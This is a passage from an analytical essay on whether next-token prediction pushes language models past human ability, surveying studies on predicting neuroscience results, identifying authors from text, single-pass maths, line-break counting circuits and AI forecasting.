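Luo and colleagues collected 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023, and neuroscientists wrote a second version of each one with a different result. For example, they swapped the roles of two brain regions or changed "decreases" to "increases", while keeping the background and methods the same and the abstract coherent. Then 171 experts, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff, picked which version in each pair they thought was real. For the language models, the researchers calculated each model's perplexity on both versions and counted the version with the lower perplexity as its choice.

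The models picked the real abstract 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for the experts and 50% for guessing. Among the 20% of answers for each abstract that came from the people who claimed the most expertise, 66.2% were right. Every model did better than the experts, and models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones. Base models did better than the chat versions made from them, so the models had learned this ability through prediction, and later training had weakened it.

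The researchers tested whether the models had memorised the abstracts by comparing each model's perplexity on a passage with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it. If a passage compresses badly but has low perplexity, the model has probably memorised it. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the test abstracts didn't. The researchers also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience articles that did not include the test items, and it too beat the experts. Slightly odd wording in the edited sentences might also have helped the models, but they did much worse when given only the sentences with the result, so they must have relied heavily on the background and methods.

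The models had been trained on far more text than the experts had read. Luo and colleagues gave Mistral-7B, an open model, extra training on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience articles, and its accuracy rose by 3%. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 22 years to finish that much text. The difficulty of abstracts for models was also only weakly correlated with their difficulty for experts (0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another).

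It's debatable whether this is superhuman computation. The predictors that define the threshold loss have unlimited memory, so the models should be compared with a neuroscientist who remembers every paper. Luo and colleagues suspect that the models combine many noisy signals from different subfields, and that reasoning step by step wouldn't help, though they didn't test this. If they are right, a scientist could take any single step the models take, but the models weigh thousands of findings at once, which no scientist does. A neuroscientist with perfect recall and a week for each abstract might do as well.

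The models' advantage has little effect on the loss. If we assume that the experts and the models were equally confident about every abstract, choosing correctly 81.4% of the time instead of 63.4% is worth

$$H(0.634)-H(0.814)\approx 0.66-0.48=0.18\text{ nats},$$

where $H(x)$ is the entropy in nats of an event with probability $x$. Over an abstract of 300 tokens, this comes to about 0.0006 nats per token. If texts of this kind made up a hundredth of the training data, the average loss would fall by 0.000006. Real reports contain more than one uncertain outcome, so the true figure is probably higher. Still, the invented table of superhuman abilities assigned a saving of 0.0005 to forecasting recorded outcomes, and this estimate suggests that was generous.

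The ability also doesn't depend on reading a study in the order a scientist would. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text, which read the conclusion first and have to predict the methods, did very well on the same test. In principle they should, because a perfect predictor's log-probabilities for the tokens of a passage add up to the same total in either direction.

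### Inferring who wrote a text

In Yudkowsky's example of made-up words, the predictor has to work out who is speaking. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested how well nine language models could infer eight personal details, including age, location and income, from 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. GPT-4, which had training beyond prediction, did best. Its first guess matched the researchers' label 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses did so 95.2% of the time. In one of the paper's examples, a user complains about an intersection where they get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 places the user in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

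This test can't show that GPT-4 infers such things more accurately than people, because people wrote the answer key. If GPT-4 made a correct inference that they had missed, they would have marked it wrong. But they also had more information than GPT-4, which saw only the comments. They could see which forum each comment came from, and they could search the web for the hardest cases. They could infer 51 of the labels only from the forum names, and GPT-4 worked out many of these from the text alone.

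The researchers rated how hard each label was to infer on a scale from 1 to 5. Labels at level 3 often took more reasoning than those at level 4, which tended to need a web search instead. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy at each level before and after a commercial tool removed names, places, dates, ages and similar details from the comments.

| Difficulty for people | GPT-4 correct, original comments | GPT-4 correct, details removed |
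|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

GPT-4 did better at level 4 than at level 3, which suggests that its knowledge of obscure facts helped more than its reasoning did. Removing the details mattered most at level 1, where people often state the answer outright. At level 5, GPT-4's score fell by less than 8 percentage points, because the remaining clues were in the way people wrote and what they wrote about.

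Newer models can sometimes name the author of a passage. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Kelsey Piper describes giving Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model with further training, 125 words from an unpublished draft. The model named her as the author, and did the same for a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. It failed to identify friends who publish little under their own names, though it sometimes guessed other people in the same circle. A reader suggested that the training data included her earlier tests of this kind, so the model now guessed her too readily. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Tom Chivers got the same result with a passage from his 2019 book, but a published book may well be in the training data.

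*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by using text that had never been public. Its largest set contains 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote in 2020 for ICML, a machine learning conference, which never released the reviews or the reviewers' names. Each model received one review at a time and had to name its writer, with no web access, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55.4% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 48.8%, Gemini 4 Argon for 37.7%, GPT-6.1 Sol for 22.3%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, for 5.4%. Random guesses from the list of reviewers would be right about 0.03% of the time.

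It's hard to find a fair human baseline for identifying authors. A close colleague might recognise a reviewer's opinions and phrasing, but nobody knows the prose of thousands of researchers. The models' advantage seems to come mostly from remembering what people have written elsewhere. Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of new short stories and novel excerpts by authors it said it knew well, but of none of the 91 by authors it said it didn't know. The same seems to hold for text written by models. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It named the exact model for about half of the texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for none of the texts by the 24 models released in 2026.

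All five models had training beyond prediction and could reason before answering. Desai and colleagues found that reasoning helped most when a model knew an author only slightly. Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest on comments by Reddit users it called a little familiar, but only from 88% to 89% on comments by users it called very familiar. A base model predicts the next token without first reasoning to recall the author, so it probably recognises fewer authors than these figures suggest.

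In the comments on the LessWrong post *Claude doesn't know who you are*, one writer reported that several Claude models had identified them. Another commenter wanted to see base models tested, for example by having one continue a blog post followed by "Posted by". The post-trained versions had given inconsistent results, so post-training seems to affect whether a model uses what it has learned.

A short calculation shows why a predictor would learn to recognise authors. Suppose a perfect predictor starts by giving equal probability to each of the 3,342 reviewers having written a review. The probability it gives to the whole review is the average of the probabilities it would give if it knew each of them to be the author. This average is at least 1/3,342 of the probability it would give if it knew the real author. Its total loss is therefore at most ln 3,342, or 8.1 nats, higher than if it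 had been given the name. Over a review of 500 tokens, that is at most about 0.016 nats per token, and less over a longer text. Inferring the author from the text therefore adds little loss, and the predictor can use what it knows about the author's habits for the rest of the review.

### How much a model can work out at once

To test Yudkowsky's point about text that took hours to write, researchers can ask a model for the answer to a maths problem without letting it write anything first. The model then has only one pass through its network before it starts its answer.

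Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, ran this test in December 2025 on fairly easy competition problems. He had Claude Opus 4.5 estimate how long a typical participant in the AIME, an exam for strong American high-school students, would need for each problem, and then found the length at which a model's immediate answers were right half the time. For Opus 4.5, this was about 3.5 minutes, and the figure had been doubling roughly every nine months. The human times are the least reliable part of the result, because no people were timed. Opus 4.5 was also trained on maths after pretraining, so a base model with the same next-token loss might do worse.

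If the trend continued, a model would solve one-hour problems in a single pass after about four more doublings, or three years. Such trends can easily break, and a good proof often takes much longer than an hour. So the evidence supports Yudkowsky's description of the task but also shows that models are far from mastering it. A model usually can't solve a problem in a single pass if it takes an author an afternoon.

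Whether solving 3.5-minute problems is superhuman depends on how much time the human gets. Nobody can solve a problem in a second if it takes a good student 3.5 minutes, so models are already superhuman at this speed. But if people get a day for each token, as in the earlier comparison, the same model does far worse than they do. This is Kulveit's objection to the rap battle.

The missing ability shows up in the loss as ordinary excess loss $e$, because the author of the solution could do the calculation. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Suppose that a model works out half of the answers with certainty and has no idea about the rest. Its average loss on an answer is

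$$\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\ln 1000\approx 3.5\text{ nats}.$$

A patient person could reduce this loss to almost zero, but the model has this difficulty only when the answer comes straight after the problem. If the author shows the working, each line gives the model the result of the previous step, and it needs to work out only the next one. This makes most mathematical writing much easier to predict than a list of answers.

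The transformer's architecture explains part of the difficulty. Each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced, so the number of layers limits how many steps a calculation can have when each step depends on the last. But every layer does an enormous number of calculations in parallel. Greenblatt also found that some recent models did better when the prompt repeated the same problem several times. The repetition adds no information and doesn't allow a longer chain of steps, but it gives the model more room for parallel calculations.

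Questions that combine facts show a similar limit. For example, to find which element's atomic number equals Mozart's age at death, a person has to recall that he died at 35 and then that element 35 is bromine. According to *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), models can fail such questions even when they answer every part correctly on its own. The paper argues that instead of working through the facts in order, models recall several likely pieces of knowledge together and extract an answer, which is closer to intuition.

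Models can do some of this reasoning, however. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes a test of Gemma-2-27B, an open Google model (the name is that of the base version). The researchers gave it pairs of items joined by an unstated link, such as a national park and its country's capital, with the country left out. Gemma needed more examples than for directly linked pairs, but with 20 examples its accuracy was high. Measurements inside the network suggested that it worked out the missing link first and then the answer. Greenblatt has since found that recent models can often combine two facts, and sometimes three, without writing anything down.

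A person who knew the facts could answer any of these questions in a few seconds. So on problems that take several steps, even models much better than the ones that beat neuroscientists do worse than a patient human.

### Counting characters to predict line breaks

Old emails, court rulings and computer code often have a fixed maximum line width. Someone writing an email doesn't count characters, because the software breaks the lines or the writer sees the edge of the page. A language model receives only a list of tokens, so to predict the next line break it has to work out how long the current line is, how long lines in this document can be, and whether the next word will fit.

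Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and added new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, the model was predicting the breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

The model starts counting characters in its first two layers. Several attention heads find the last line break and estimate how many tokens have followed it. They multiply that number by an average of about four characters per token and adjust for longer or shorter tokens. Each head's estimate is rough, but their sum is much more accurate. The five most important heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variation in the character count, and 11 heads across the first two layers account for 97%.

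The model represents the count as a position on a curve that twists through six dimensions, and the line's maximum width as a position on a similar curve. Other attention heads then rotate one curve until it nearly lines up with the other. These heads respond strongly when the line is almost full. A single head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model uses several that respond at different distances from the edge. Near the end of the network, the model compares the space left with the length of the likely next word, and predicts a line break if the word won't fit.

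The researchers tested this account by changing the model's internal numbers. When they removed the six dimensions that hold the count, the loss rose a lot on line breaks but hardly at all on other tokens. When they replaced the stored count with the value for a different position, the model changed its prediction of whether to break the line. They could also cause wrong predictions with strings of characters that disrupted the counting heads.

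The character count of a line is another thing the predictor infers and the author doesn't, like the players' skill in Karvonen's chess model. This inference isn't superhuman, because anyone can count the characters with a finger, and more accurately than the model. Early in the network, the best count the researchers could extract was off by about five characters. The model uses many rough estimates made at once, while a person would count one by one.

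Counting characters to predict line breaks reduces loss substantially on text with fixed-width lines, which explains why models learn it early. If a document has lines of 80 characters and each token has about five, a line break occurs roughly once every 16 tokens. A predictor that used only this frequency would have a loss of 0.23 nats per token from line breaks alone. Counting removes most of that loss, but some remains because the next word is uncertain. Chinchilla's total excess loss is about 0.16 nats per token by Besiroglu and colleagues' formula. If one token in a hundred were in such text, counting would save about 0.002 nats per token over the whole training set, nearly 30 times the made-up figure for reversing hashes and factoring.

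Claude 3.5 Haiku has had training beyond prediction, but Gurnee and colleagues point out that even tiny models can predict line breaks if they have enough context. Michaud and colleagues sorted the skills of the smallest Pythia model, a base model with 70 million parameters, into 400 groups, one of which was predicting line breaks. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same skill in open models from four families, including a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. They found that size alone does not determine how well a model handles line breaks, so differences in data and design also matter.

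### Forecasting the news

Forecasting tournaments come close to testing Yudkowsky's example of predicting a news story. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, written in summer 2026, Scott Alexander compares programs with the best human forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website. In the site's spring tournament of about fifty questions, such as who would win an election, people took the first two places and a program from the company Preseen came third. Alexander concludes that the best people and programs are too close to separate. If he had to choose, he would put people very slightly ahead overall and programs very slightly ahead in finance.

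We can learn little about next-token prediction from these results, because the programs do much more than predict the next word. They use commercial models with further training, inside software that guides them through long research. When Alexander asked one whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040, it worked for five minutes, ran several copies of itself to search the web and cited 212 sources. A base model reading the first half of a news story can't look anything up or reason at length before it predicts the next word. The tournament is closer to the indirect method in Christiano's proposed comparison, where a model reasons in words before answering. Nobody in the tournament measured how well the same model predicts directly.

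Alexander also discusses an argument by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two critics of predictions of rapid AI progress, that much of the uncertainty about events such as elections is irreducible and that skilled people are already close to the limit. If they are right, human forecasts are close to the entropy floor on these questions, and a better mind would hardly lower the loss. Alexander disagrees with them on most things but admits that he has found no decisive refutation. He expects the answer to become clear within two years, as the programs either overtake the best human forecasters or level off at about the same skill.

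### Broad inference and long chains of reasoning

These results don't fit on a single scale from below human to above human. Base models with 7 billion parameters predict the results of experiments better than neuroscientists do. Much stronger models with further training still can't solve in one pass a problem that a good high-school student solves in ten minutes. If models acquired abilities in the order that people find them difficult, we would expect them to solve the high-school problem before they could predict experiments better than neuroscientists.

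The tasks that models do well involve combining many weak clues, which a model can evaluate in parallel. These tasks include predicting the result of an experiment, guessing where someone lives and recognising a reviewer. Models count characters in the same way, by combining many rough estimates into a good one. A model that has read millions of papers and forum posts also has more clues to combine than any person. Long calculations are harder for models because each step depends on the previous one and a single pass has a limited number of steps.

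A model that predicts neuroscience results better than any neuroscientist may therefore already have slightly reduced $s$, the excess loss from inferences that no author could make. Its failures at arithmetic and at combining facts still contribute to $e$, the ordinary part of the excess loss.

The evidence supports Yudkowsky's view that training can teach models to do things that the people who wrote the text can't, even when the models' predictions are far from perfect. It also supports Christiano's reply, since none of these abilities is clearly necessary for the loss that models have reached. The neuroscience result is the strongest candidate for superhuman computation in a base model, but its effect on the average loss is tiny. The strongest result about authors comes from models trained further after pretraining, and depends mainly on the models having read what those authors wrote.

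Commercial models make up for much of their weakness at long calculations by writing out their reasoning, which gives them as many forward passes as they need. This improves their answers but not their predictions of human text. A base model reading an essay can't write out its reasoning before predicting each word, so its loss reflects only what it can compute as it reads.
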